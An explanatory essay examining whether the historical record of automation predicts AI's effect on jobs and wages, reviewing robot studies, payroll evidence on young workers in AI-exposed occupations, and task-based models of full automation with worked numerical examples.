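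Public spending also supported demand for services. Governments pay for most schooling, and in the United States they pay for much of health care through Medicare and Medicaid, the programs for older people and people with low incomes. The hours that American teenagers spent on school rose nearly fourfold between 1900 and 2005, which required many more teachers. Baumol's mechanism makes such services more expensive relative to goods, so families might have bought less of them if they had paid for them directly. Governments could expand these services again, but they raise much of their revenue from taxes on pay. If machines moved income from workers to owners, governments would have to tax profits more heavily to finance the same expansion.

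Income growth is the most general of the three, and it will recur if automation makes people richer and they spend the gains on work that other people do. Neither condition is certain. Typical American pay grew much more slowly than productivity after 1979, and higher spending on a service creates few jobs if machines can provide it.

Retail shows how a service can start to lose workers as its productivity rises, as manufacturing has. Deming and colleagues report that the number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, while the economy added more than 19 million jobs. By then, output per hour in retail was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, compared with 2 percent across the economy, as online shops replaced sales staff. Some of the work moved to other occupations. The number of people who stock shelves and fill orders rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million,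 and the number of light delivery truck drivers rose by 29 percent.

Low-paid service jobs, such as cleaning, food service and personal care, grew quickly in the 1990s and 2000s and employed many people who might once have worked in factories. Growth stalled in all of these groups in the early 2010s, and by 2024 employment in every group except health support was back to about its level of twenty years earlier. Deming and colleagues think the main reason was rising wages in these jobs, which would mean that employers had trouble finding staff. If so, the stall does not show that services can't employ more people.

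### The claim that 60 percent of jobs are new

Bank of America's claim that 60 percent of today's jobs did not exist in 1940 goes back to *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses the index of job titles that Census Bureau staff consult to classify people's descriptions of their work. The index lists tens of thousands of titles, and staff add one when enough people report a job that fits no existing entry. The researchers compared successive editions to find the titles added since 1940, then removed those that merely reworded old ones, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already there.

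The Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so the 60 percent is an estimate. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles are new and a million people work in it, the method assigns 600,000 of them to new work. The true number could be much lower if most people in the occupation still use an old title. For 1940, the researchers could check the method against workers' own descriptions. Occupations with a larger share of new titles had more people in new work, but the increase was less than one for one, which suggests the method overstates new work where new titles are common. The Bureau also leaves most extinct titles in the index, which causes an error in the other direction by making new titles a smaller share of the total.

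A new title also doesn't have to mean a new kind of work. The index gained "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "sommelier" in 2010, but people had long done both jobs, in numbers too small for a separate entry. So it is accurate to say only that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in job specialties that the Census Bureau had not listed in 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

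The pace of new work varies widely from decade to decade. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* uses the same data to calculate the share of employment in job titles added since the previous edition it covers, and quotes earlier estimates by the economist Jeffrey Lin.

| Year measured | Share in newly added titles, data from Autor and colleagues | Share in new work, Lin |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 9.7% | – |
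| 1950 | 26.7% | – |
| 1980 | – | 8.5% |
| 1990 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| 2000 | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| 2018 | 9.9% | – |

The 1950 figure is high partly because the Bureau reorganized its index, so some of the 60 percent may also reflect the reorganization. The 2018 figure covers 18 years, so it equals about 5.5 percent per decade. The two sets of estimates disagree about whether the 1980s or the 1990s produced more new work, so neither reliably shows whether the creation of new work is speeding up or slowing down.

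Even an exact figure could not show that new work replaced what machines took over. If machines eliminate 70 of a town's 100 jobs and 45 jobs with new titles appear, 60 percent of the town's 75 jobs are new, but the town has a quarter fewer jobs than before. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* tries to compare gains with losses. Titles added between 1990 and 2018 account for about 32.4 million full-time jobs, while the occupations that shrank in those years lost 11.1 million. The occupations that did not keep pace with total employment had 29.6 million fewer jobs than if they had, slightly less than the number the new titles supplied. But this comparison uses the actual growth in total employment as its baseline, so it would miss any reduction that automation caused in that total. Some occupations also shrank because of trade.

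Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in factory and office jobs with middling pay. Autor and colleagues found that new work for people without a college education has since appeared mainly in low-paid personal and health services. A worker whose old job disappeared could therefore find a new one and still be worse off.

### Whether jobs changed faster in the past

Defenders of the argument from history can also cite the finding by Deming and colleagues that the American job market was more turbulent in the past than in the digital era. Deming and colleagues measured this turbulence, which they call churn, by adding up the sizes of the changes in 20 occupation groups' shares of employment over a decade, counting rises and falls alike. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, adding 1.7 and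 1.4 points to churn.

Occupational churn was highest between 1940 and 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and transport's share fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars replaced railroads. Churn was lower from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period since the data begin in 1880. The combined employment ratio for men and women did not collapse in the decades of high churn, which is good evidence that an economy can survive large shifts between occupations.

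However, churn can be high even when nobody changes jobs. Suppose 50 men work on farms and 50 in factories, and 50 women then take their first jobs as clerks. Each occupation now has a third of the workers, so churn is 67 points, although every man still has his old job. Some of the high churn between 1940 and 1970 came about this way, because clerical work was growing rapidly and more women were taking paid jobs.

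Employment can also shift between occupations through retirement, without layoffs. Farming's share of employment fell by 20 to 25 percent each decade between 1880 and 1980. If a working life lasts 40 years, about a quarter of workers retire every decade, so the farm share could have fallen that fast without any farmer quitting, as long as enough farmers' children chose other work. In practice, many farmers did leave in mid-career.

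Factories lost 20 percent of their jobs in the seven years after 2000. At the same rate of retirement, about 17 percent of their workers would have left in that time, so factories would have had to lay people off even if they had hired nobody. Many plants closed, so younger workers lost their jobs along with older ones. In research that Houseman cites, workers who lost jobs in mass layoffs were still earning about 20 percent less than similar workers 15 to 20 years later. A shift between sectors can therefore do lasting harm even if total employment doesn't change, when it happens faster than older workers retire.

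Churn was higher between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s, although it was unusually low up to 2019. Deming and colleagues could not tell whether the rise was a temporary result of the pandemic or an early sign of disruption by AI. Chatbots can have played almost no part in it, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. The figure for 2010 to 2022 covers 12 years, while most earlier ones cover 10, so shares had more time to change.

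## Estimating the effect of automation itself

Adjusting for population growth, women's entry into paid work, retirement and trade narrows down automation's effect on employment but does not isolate it. Holding women's employment at its 1950 level, for example, leaves a fall of up to 5 percentage points in the American employment ratio between 1950 and 2000. That fall is a residual, the change that remains after an analyst subtracts the influences she can measure. It combines the effects of automation with those of longer schooling, earlier retirement, disability benefits and anything else not subtracted. Some of these effects may also cancel out. If machines had lowered the ratio by 3 points and higher public spending had raised it by 3, the residual would show neither effect.

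The same problem arises with a single occupation. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that radiologists are now in higher demand, and that some hospitals and imaging centers have backlogs of more than a month, even though more than 500 AI imaging products have been approved. But part of that demand comes from an aging population, and hospitals might have needed even more radiologists without the software.

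Researchers isolate automation's effect by comparing places, industries or workers that are similar but differ in how much of their work machines took over. They use the less exposed group to estimate what would have happened to the more exposed group without the additional automation.

### Tasks, machines and wages

Many of these comparisons rely on a framework from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019). It treats production as a list of tasks that people or machines can do, and it distinguishes three effects of new technology on the demand for labor.

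Suppose a delivery company buys machines that sort parcels. The people who sorted them lose that task, which is the displacement effect. The productivity effect is that deliveries become cheaper, so customers order more of them, the company needs more drivers, and customers have money left over to spend elsewhere. Later the company may create new work, such as planning routes for the larger volume of parcels. If people do that work better than machines, the demand for labor rises again, which is the reinstatement effect.

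The simplest version of the framework assumes that spending on each task stays the same whoever does it. If machines do a share *a* of the tasks, their owners receive that share of income and workers receive the rest:

wage = (1 − a) × output ÷ labor

This is the labor share formula rearranged, with 1 − a as the labor share. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 a year and machines do 40 percent of the tasks. The wage is 0.60 × $100,000 = $60,000. If machines take over another 2 percent of the tasks and output per worker doesn't change, the wage falls to 0.58 × $100,000 = $58,000. Output per worker would have to rise by about 3.4 percent, to about $103,400 ($60,000 ÷ 0.58), to bring the wage back to $60,000.

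Whether output rises that much depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the people they replace. If the machines do the tasks at 70 percent of the old cost, the same spending buys 1.43 times as much of them. These tasks are only 2 percent of the total, so output rises by a factor of about 1.43^0.02, or 0.7 percent, and the wage falls to about $58,400. If the machines cost a tenth as much as the workers did, output rises by a factor of 10^0.02, or 4.7 percent, and the wage rises to about $60,700. Workers therefore lose most when the machines are only slightly cheaper than they are. This could help explain Bivens and Zipperer's observation that typical American pay grew well in periods of fast productivity growth.

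New tasks counteract automation. If machines do 42 of 100 tasks and 5 new tasks appear that only people can do, the automated share falls back to 42 ÷ 105 = 0.40. If output per worker is at its original level, the wage returns to $60,000.

The formula describes what employers can pay, so it predicts lower employment instead of lower wages if people refuse to work for less. It also leaves out bargaining power, so it cannot settle whether machines or employers held down American pay. Even the Economic Policy Institute, which blames policy for holding down pay, accepts the productivity effect. It argues that without technological advances, typical pay would have grown far less since 1979 and might have fallen.

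Acemoglu and Restrepo used the framework to explain why American employment has grown more slowly in recent decades. They attribute the slowdown to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced the demand for labor by about 0.5 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by about the same amount. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced demand by about 0.7 percent a year and reinstatement restored only about half of that.

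These estimates come from labor's share of income in each industry. Where the share fell by more than changes in wages and equipment costs could explain, Acemoglu and Restrepo counted the difference as displacement, and where it rose, as reinstatement. But the labor share would also fall if unions weakened or companies gained the power to charge higher prices. The estimates are therefore also residuals, though smaller and better defined than the change in total employment.

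### Robots in American local labor markets

In a later study, *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) measured automation directly by studying industrial robots, which work without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different jobs, such as welding, painting or packing. Looms and cranes do not count. Between 1993 and 2007, American companies added about one robot per thousand workers. The car industry used 38 percent of all robots.

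"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. It estimated each zone's exposure to robots from the industries the zone had before robots spread. If car plants added 20 robots per thousand workers, for example, a zone with a tenth of its workers in car plants would have an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers.

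American companies might have bought robots for reasons that also affected jobs, such as bad relations with their workers. To limit this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots through the same industries in European countries that had adopted them earlier. A car plant closing in Ohio could not have caused robots to spread in Europe. A worldwide change in the car industry could still have affected both European robot use and American jobs, so they also adjusted for other influences, including Chinese imports and the number of routine jobs in each zone.

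One more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone that had no exposure. Allowing for statistical error, the employment effect was probably between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The 0.39-point estimate amounts to about six jobs per robot, which is probably more than each robot replaced directly. Factory workers who lost jobs or pay spent less locally, and employment also fell in construction, shops and personal services.

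Several checks support a causal reading. The zones that were later most exposed were not already falling behind between 1970 and 1990. The results also hold without Detroit, the most exposed zone. Zones whose industries invested heavily in computers or other equipment had no such losses, as the task framework predicts for machines that do not take over workers' tasks.

The estimates do depend on the years:

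| Period | Effect on employment ratio, in points | Effect on hourly wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 | −0.77% |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 | −1.19% |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 | −1.13% |

Job losses are smaller and pay losses larger over the longest period than over 1990–2007, possibly because some people eventually went back to work for less money. But the longest period also includes the 2007–2009 recession, which could have affected exposed zones differently.

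### Studies that found no net loss of jobs

David Autor and Anna Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor-Displacing?*, studied a much broader set of technologies in 28 industries across 18 OECD countries from 1970. They measured technological progress by total factor productivity growth, the growth in output that additional workers and equipment do not explain. They used each industry's progress across countries to filter out events specific to a single country.

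Autor and Salomons also followed the effects of productivity growth beyond the industry where it occurred. If steel mills need fewer workers per ton, steel gets cheaper, car makers can sell more cars, and people with higher real incomes buy more of everything. They found that employment fell in the industries where productivity grew, but that gains in the industries that buy from them and from higher national income made up for the losses. Labor's share of income also fell where productivity grew, and no rise elsewhere made up for that. Their result supports the historical argument that automation is harmless to total employment, but not that it is harmless to workers' share of income.

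This conflicts less with the robot study than it seems. Total factor productivity covers every kind of improvement, including better management and better materials, many of which replace no workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found no job losses from productivity growth in general, only from robots. The weak point in the reassuring result is the gain from higher national income, because many other things change when a country gets richer.

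Some studies have found that robots did not significantly reduce total employment. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries using the same source of robot data as Acemoglu and Restrepo. They found that robots raised productivity and wages and reduced the employment of low-skilled workers, without a significant fall in total employment. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, compared German regions much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had compared American ones. They found that robots reduced factory employment, but new jobs in services fully offset the loss.

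German manufacturers mostly kept their existing workers, who often took on new tasks in the same plant. The harm fell mainly on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing. Similar technology can therefore reduce local employment in one country and leave it unchanged in another, depending partly on what employers do with workers whose tasks are automated, so it is risky to treat any single estimate as the effect of automation.

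### Why these comparisons do not give a national total

A comparison between places measures only the difference between them. Anything that automation does to every place equally cancels out.

Suppose two towns each have 1,000 adults and 600 jobs. A factory in Northtown installs robots that take over the work of 20 people, and Southtown gets no robots. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| What else happens | Jobs in Northtown | Jobs in Southtown | Gap between towns | Both towns together |
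|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Cheaper goods create 25 jobs in each town | +5 | +25 | 20 | +30 |
| Lower spending by workers costs 10 jobs in each town | −30 | −10 | 20 | −40 |

A researcher comparing the towns would estimate a loss of 20 jobs in every case, although the two towns together gain 30 jobs in one case and lose 40 in another. Defenders of the argument from history can fairly object that regional studies leave out the lower prices and higher incomes on which it mainly relies, because these spread across the whole country. But the studies also leave out harm that spreads in the same way.

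Trade between places can distort the gap itself. Suppose Northtown's factory uses its robots to undercut a competitor in Southtown and takes 15 jobs' worth of business from it. Northtown then loses only 5 jobs and Southtown loses 15, so the robots seem to have helped Northtown, although the two towns together have lost 20 jobs.

Migration can distort the comparison in a similar way. If the 20 displaced workers all move to Southtown and fail to find work there, Northtown has 580 jobs for 980 adults, an employment rate of 59.2 percent. Southtown has 600 jobs for 1,020 adults, or 58.8 percent. The comparison again suggests that robots helped slightly.

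Comparisons between industries have the same limitation. If automation in steel mills makes steel cheaper, which raises incomes, and people spend the extra money in restaurants, then automation has helped the restaurant industry, but a simple comparison would treat restaurants as the unaffected group. Autor and Salomons therefore had to estimate the effects on customers and on national demand separately.

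To estimate the national effect of robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model in which commuting zones trade with each other, robots lower the price of goods that people buy everywhere, and part of the profit goes to owners in other zones. With these effects included, one more robot per thousand workers is estimated to lower the employment-to-population ratio by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.39, and wages by 0.42 percent instead of 0.77. Each robot eliminates about 3.3 jobs nationally, compared with about six locally. These national figures depend on assumptions about how much trade and profits spread the gains, and comparing zones cannot test those assumptions.

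Abraham and Kearney ranked robots second behind Chinese imports as a cause of the fall in the employment ratio, using a local figure of 5.6 jobs lost per robot. With 3.3 instead, the loss by 2018 falls from 1.1 million jobs to about 660,000, and the effect on the ratio falls from 0.43 to about 0.26 points. Robots stay second, but their contribution is small next to the 3.8-point fall in the ratio. Robots are only one kind of automation, so the total effect could be larger or smaller.

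### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Studies of AI apply the same design to occupations. The best-known one, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take over or assist with, and compares their employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

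The study found no sign that AI had reduced employment across the economy. Employment in its sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. These figures somewhat overstate growth in the wider economy, because the sample is limited to firms that survived the whole period, and such firms tend to grow faster than firms in general.

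Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported 13 and 16 percent, but those figures adjusted for changes at each firm and are not directly comparable with the 19 percent.

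Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from less hiring, while the rate at which people left their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Base pay did not adjust in the same way, so a study of wages alone would have missed the change.

The researchers also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed whole tasks to Claude. In occupations where people mostly worked on tasks together with Claude, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The task framework predicts this pattern if AI displaces some workers and makes others more productive.

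Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. The next table shows how much their adjustments for other occupational characteristics change the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Adjustment | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
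| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates or remote work changes little, so neither seems to explain the gap. Adjusting for education removes half of it or more, and what remains is not clearly different from zero. The data cannot show whether this adjustment is right. If the market for young graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, education is a confounder, and the smaller estimates are better. But language models are especially good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. If that is why employers hire fewer graduates, adjusting for education removes part of the effect of AI.

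Another difficulty is that exposed and unexposed occupations had already moved apart during the pandemic, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, so the later fall is not just a return to normal. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. However, their estimates are larger than those from national surveys, and the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

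Even if AI caused the whole gap, 19 percent is not the share of young people's jobs that it eliminated. The exposed occupations employed about 57 percent of the age group in November 2022, and the group's total employment had fallen by about 2 percent by June 2026. If employment in every occupation would otherwise have grown by 10 percent, AI reduced the group's employment by about 12 percent of its original level. But some people who could not get exposed jobs probably took other jobs, which would have raised employment in the comparison group. If the group's total employment would otherwise have stayed level, the reduction was only about 2 percent. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even the higher figure is about 1 percent of all jobs, too little to stand out when total employment grew by 6 percent.

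### Evidence that AI has had little effect

Unemployment among recent graduates has not risen in the same way. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the household survey to study June, July and August 2026, when many graduates look for their first jobs. The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

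This result could be compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop is employed, so she does not raise Fairlie and Wu's unemployment rate, but she is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data. If many graduates did this, their pay probably suffered more than their employment. The household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so a moderate increase in their unemployment might not be statistically significant. Still, if AI had sharply reduced the number of jobs open to graduates of every kind, some increase in their unemployment should have been visible.

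Evidence from Denmark is more reassuring. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) used government records of earnings and hours and found effects close to zero. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* reports that they could rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after workers adopted AI, but two years may be too short for employers to reorganize work.

Online freelancing reacted much faster. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of platforms where clients hire people for single projects. It reported that demand for skills AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for AI-related work grew. A client can stop buying translations at any time, whereas a company with a translation department has to reorganize it or wait for people to leave. Freelancing may therefore be an early sign of what will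 happen elsewhere, but it may also exaggerate the eventual effect, because a freelance project is often a single task and most jobs combine many.

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026), Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang looked for an effect across the whole economy, using government data on job gains and losses in 72 industries through the first quarter of 2026. Workplaces that were open in late 2022 lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, no faster than in the preceding years, and new workplaces more than replaced those jobs. The loss was about 14.7 percent in industries with high exposure to language models and about 12.5 percent in those with low exposure. The 2.2-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could reflect sizable job losses from AI, no effect, or even a small benefit.

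An industry's total employment can also hide changes within it. If a bank hires fewer junior analysts and more experienced advisers, its headcount may not change. Esposito and Zhang expect an effect to appear first in the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found their gap.

New companies may create jobs that payroll records are slow to capture. Esposito and Zhang cite one study in which the number of new firms rose by more than 10 percent after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI can help with starting a business. Another study they cite found an increase of about 20 percent in industries more exposed to AI. Many new firms have no employees at first, and the jobs they create can take many years to add up. In the computing era, companies founded in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of American payroll workers by 1998. If the new firms grow in a similar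 way, an early count of jobs lost at existing companies would overstate the net loss. The studies cannot yet show whether they will, because most of the firms have not had time to hire.

Esposito and Zhang also built a model to see how large an effect the payroll data could detect. If AI suddenly became 50 percent more efficient and companies could adjust their output only gradually, hours of paid work would fall by about 4.6 percent, equivalent to roughly 7.5 million American jobs. The data rule out a loss of that size. If the same improvement spread through the economy over seven years, hours would fall by at most 0.23 percent, or fewer than 400,000 jobs, and then recover. That decline is too small to distinguish from no effect in payroll data. The recovery results from the model's assumptions, including how readily people buy more as prices fall. These studies also try to measure the effect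 of a technology that most American businesses had not yet started using. The share using AI rose from 17 percent in November 2025 to 24 percent in October 2026.

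## What the record implies for transformative AI

The AI systems that businesses use in 2026 do a limited set of tasks, as tractors and cash machines did. Transformative AI would do most or all of the tasks that people do, so the historical record can't directly show its effects. People still draw several inferences from that record, some much safer than others.

| Inference | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
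| Labor-saving technology does not by itself cause lasting mass unemployment | Supported | American unemployment was 3.8 percent in 1948 and 4.0 percent in November 2026, and men's falling employment has other large causes |
| Economies can absorb large increases in the number of workers | Supported | Britain's population tripled in a century while the share of people in work stayed roughly flat or fell somewhat, and millions of American women found paid jobs |
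| Workers as a group gain from automation in the long run | Partly supported | Real wages rose greatly over a century, but they stalled for decades at a time, and other causes contributed to the rise |
| Wages will hold if machines do most tasks | Unsupported | Workers have always been able to move to tasks that machines could not do |
| The transition will be painless | Unsupported | American workers who lost jobs in mass layoffs still earned about 20 percent less 15 to 20 years later |

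An unsupported claim can still be true. Defenders of the argument from history may also object that the fourth verdict is too strict, because machines already do most of the work that people did in 1800. In *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark (2006) estimates that living standards in the richest countries are 10 to 20 times the world average in 1800.

Wages held up because people found new work, and the objection rests on the assumption that new work will again need people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to doubt this. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can, and they argue that new jobs mostly require new combinations of small abilities that people have always had. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try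 again. If AI has all of those abilities, it can do the new job as soon as the job appears.

A popular reply to worries about AI has the same gap. Fortune (2026) reported on an essay from the venture capital firm a16z that called fears of a "permanent underclass" the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do. The essay is right that human wants keep growing, and the first two rows of the table are good evidence against a fixed amount of work. But growing wants don't guarantee work for people, because machines could supply everything people want.

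### Evidence that fits both optimism and pessimism

Evidence favors one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under the first. The next table uses invented numbers to show how this applies to the argument from history, where the evidence is two centuries of partial automation without lasting mass unemployment.

| Hypothesis | Belief before the evidence | Chance of this evidence if true | Product | Belief after |
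|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any automation destroys jobs for good | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Partial automation is benign, and full automation will be too | 40% | 90% | 36% | 49.3% |
| Partial automation is benign, but full automation will cut wages sharply | 40% | 90% | 36% | 49.3% |

The last column divides each product by their total, 73 percent. The evidence almost rules out the view that automation of any kind destroys jobs for good. The optimistic and pessimistic views of full automation both become more likely, but they remain equally likely because both predicted that past automation would be harmless.

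An optimist could dispute the equal chances. Perhaps economies that adapt well to partial automation also adapt well to full automation, so the benign record would have been less likely in a world where full automation does harm. If the chance of a benign record in that world is 60 percent instead of 90, the optimistic view ends with a probability of 59 percent and the pessimistic one with 39. History is then modest evidence for optimism. How far the chances differ depends on why past automation was benign. If wages rose because people kept doing tasks that machines could not, a pessimist would have expected the record as confidently as an optimist.

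Better evidence would come from cases where machines took over nearly all the work, and single industries and occupations come closest. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) describes the economist James Bessen's finding that textile employment rose for decades after power looms cut the labor needed for each yard of cloth, because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more. Once people had enough cloth, further automation reduced employment. Steel and cars followed the same path, and the number of American bank tellers also rose before it fell. A long period of growth in an industry therefore did not show that its workers' jobs were safe. Those workers could look for work in other industries, but workers displaced by full automation would not have that option.

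### The wage formula close to full automation

In the simplest version of the task framework, the wage equals the share of tasks left to people multiplied by output per worker, or (1 − *a*) × output per worker. Taking over another 5 percent of tasks does much more damage when few tasks remain:

| Share of tasks that machines do | Growth in output per worker needed to keep wages level |
|---|---|
| From 0.40 to 0.45 | 9% |
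| From 0.70 to 0.75 | 20% |
| From 0.90 to 0.95 | 100% |
| From 0.95 to 0.99 | 400% |

If output per worker is $600,000 and machines do 90 percent of the tasks, the wage is $60,000. If machines do 95 percent, output per worker must reach $1.2 million to keep the wage at $60,000.

The savings from replacing people in those tasks cannot produce that growth. If machines do the newly automated 5 percent of tasks at a tenth of the old cost, output rises by a factor of 10^0.05, or about 12 percent. To double output, they would have to do those tasks at about a millionth of the old cost (2^20 is roughly a million). Cheaper machines could double output more easily in the tasks that were already automated, which are 90 percent of the total, because costs there would have to fall by only about 54 percent. Whether wages hold therefore depends less on which jobs AI takes next than on how quickly it lowers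 costs in the tasks that are already automated.

The formula assumes that the share of income spent on each task never changes. But when some tasks become cheap, people may spend a larger share of their income on the rest, as they did on haircuts and schooling, which would keep wages higher than the formula predicts. The formula also gives a wage of zero when machines can do everything. That cannot be right, because a person could still do a task in place of a machine and save the cost of running it. It also takes output as given, although output depends on how many machines people build and whether there is enough land and energy to run them.

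### What models of full automation conclude

Korinek and Suh include some of these missing pieces. In their model, tasks differ in how much computing power a machine needs to perform them, and the tasks complement each other, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing less of another. Suppose there are ten machines for each worker, and each machine does as much as one person in any task it can perform. If *s* is the share of tasks that machines can do, their equations give:

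output per worker = 1 ÷ (*s*² ÷ 10 + (1 − *s*)²)

wage = (output per worker × (1 − *s*))²

These versions use their value of 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one task replaces another. The units are chosen so that the wage without automation is 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
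| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Until machines can do about 70 percent of tasks, automation makes workers more valuable, because people concentrate on what machines can't do. After that, too many people crowd into too few tasks. Beyond about 91 percent, some people have to do tasks that machines also do, and they earn only what a machine earns. When tasks complement each other even more strongly, the change is more sudden. In another of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent. Someone who had seen only the rise would reasonably have expected it to continue.

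The number of machines also matters. With 100 machines per worker instead of ten, the wage at 90 percent automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2, because the few tasks left to humans would limit a much larger economy. In Korinek and Suh's account, automation therefore pulls wages down while building more machines pushes them up. But if machines can do every task, the wage is 1 however many machines there are.

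If some tasks always remain for people, their results depend on how fast automation proceeds. With the values they chose, wages grow at 2 percent a year if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, roughly the experience of advanced countries over the past century. Faster automation raises wage growth until the share shrinks by 9 percent a year. Beyond that rate wages grow more slowly, and if the share shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, they collapse. At 1 percent a year, the remaining share halves in about 70 years, and at 18 percent in about four. These thresholds depend on the assumption that machines return 50 percent a year before depreciation. With a return of 30 percent, the threshold for collapse would be 8 percent a year instead of 18.

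Korinek and Suh also simulated full automation over 20 years and over five. In the 20-year simulation, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year one, they collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long list of hard ones. Wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make people scarce again.

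Two additions to the model change the outlook, one for the worse and one for the better. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, labor eventually stops being scarce even if some tasks always remain for workers. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even if machines could do everything.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), by a co-author of the robot studies, reaches a milder conclusion about wages. It assumes that AI can do all valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. Machines then take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. People may keep some other work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, because computing power is more useful elsewhere. But no one can earn more than it would cost to replace them. If the computing power needed to do a translator's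 work costs $12 an hour, her wage cannot stay above $12. As computing power grows, workers' share of national income falls toward zero, though their wages do not.

In Restrepo's model, total wages are at least as high after the arrival of AGI as before it, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Employers outside would have to match what workers could earn there. He acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with AI companies for them. He expects the resulting harm to be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

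Much of the difference between the two models comes from their starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing. That economy resembles the first row of the table above, where wages are the same as in the last row. Workers today are somewhere in the middle of the table, where machines already raise their pay. To earn as much as they do now, people in a zone without AI would need trucks, tools and buildings, but the owners of those things might earn far more by investing in AI.

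Caselli and Manning (2017) reach the most optimistic conclusion in *Robot Arithmetic*. They show that new technology raises the average real wage as long as it does not make investment goods, such as machines, more expensive relative to consumer goods. The extra output must go to workers or owners of capital. If machines become cheaper, existing machines earn less and new machines earn only what they add, so the rest goes to workers. At least one type of worker must gain even if machines become relatively more expensive, and all workers gain if they can move freely between occupations.

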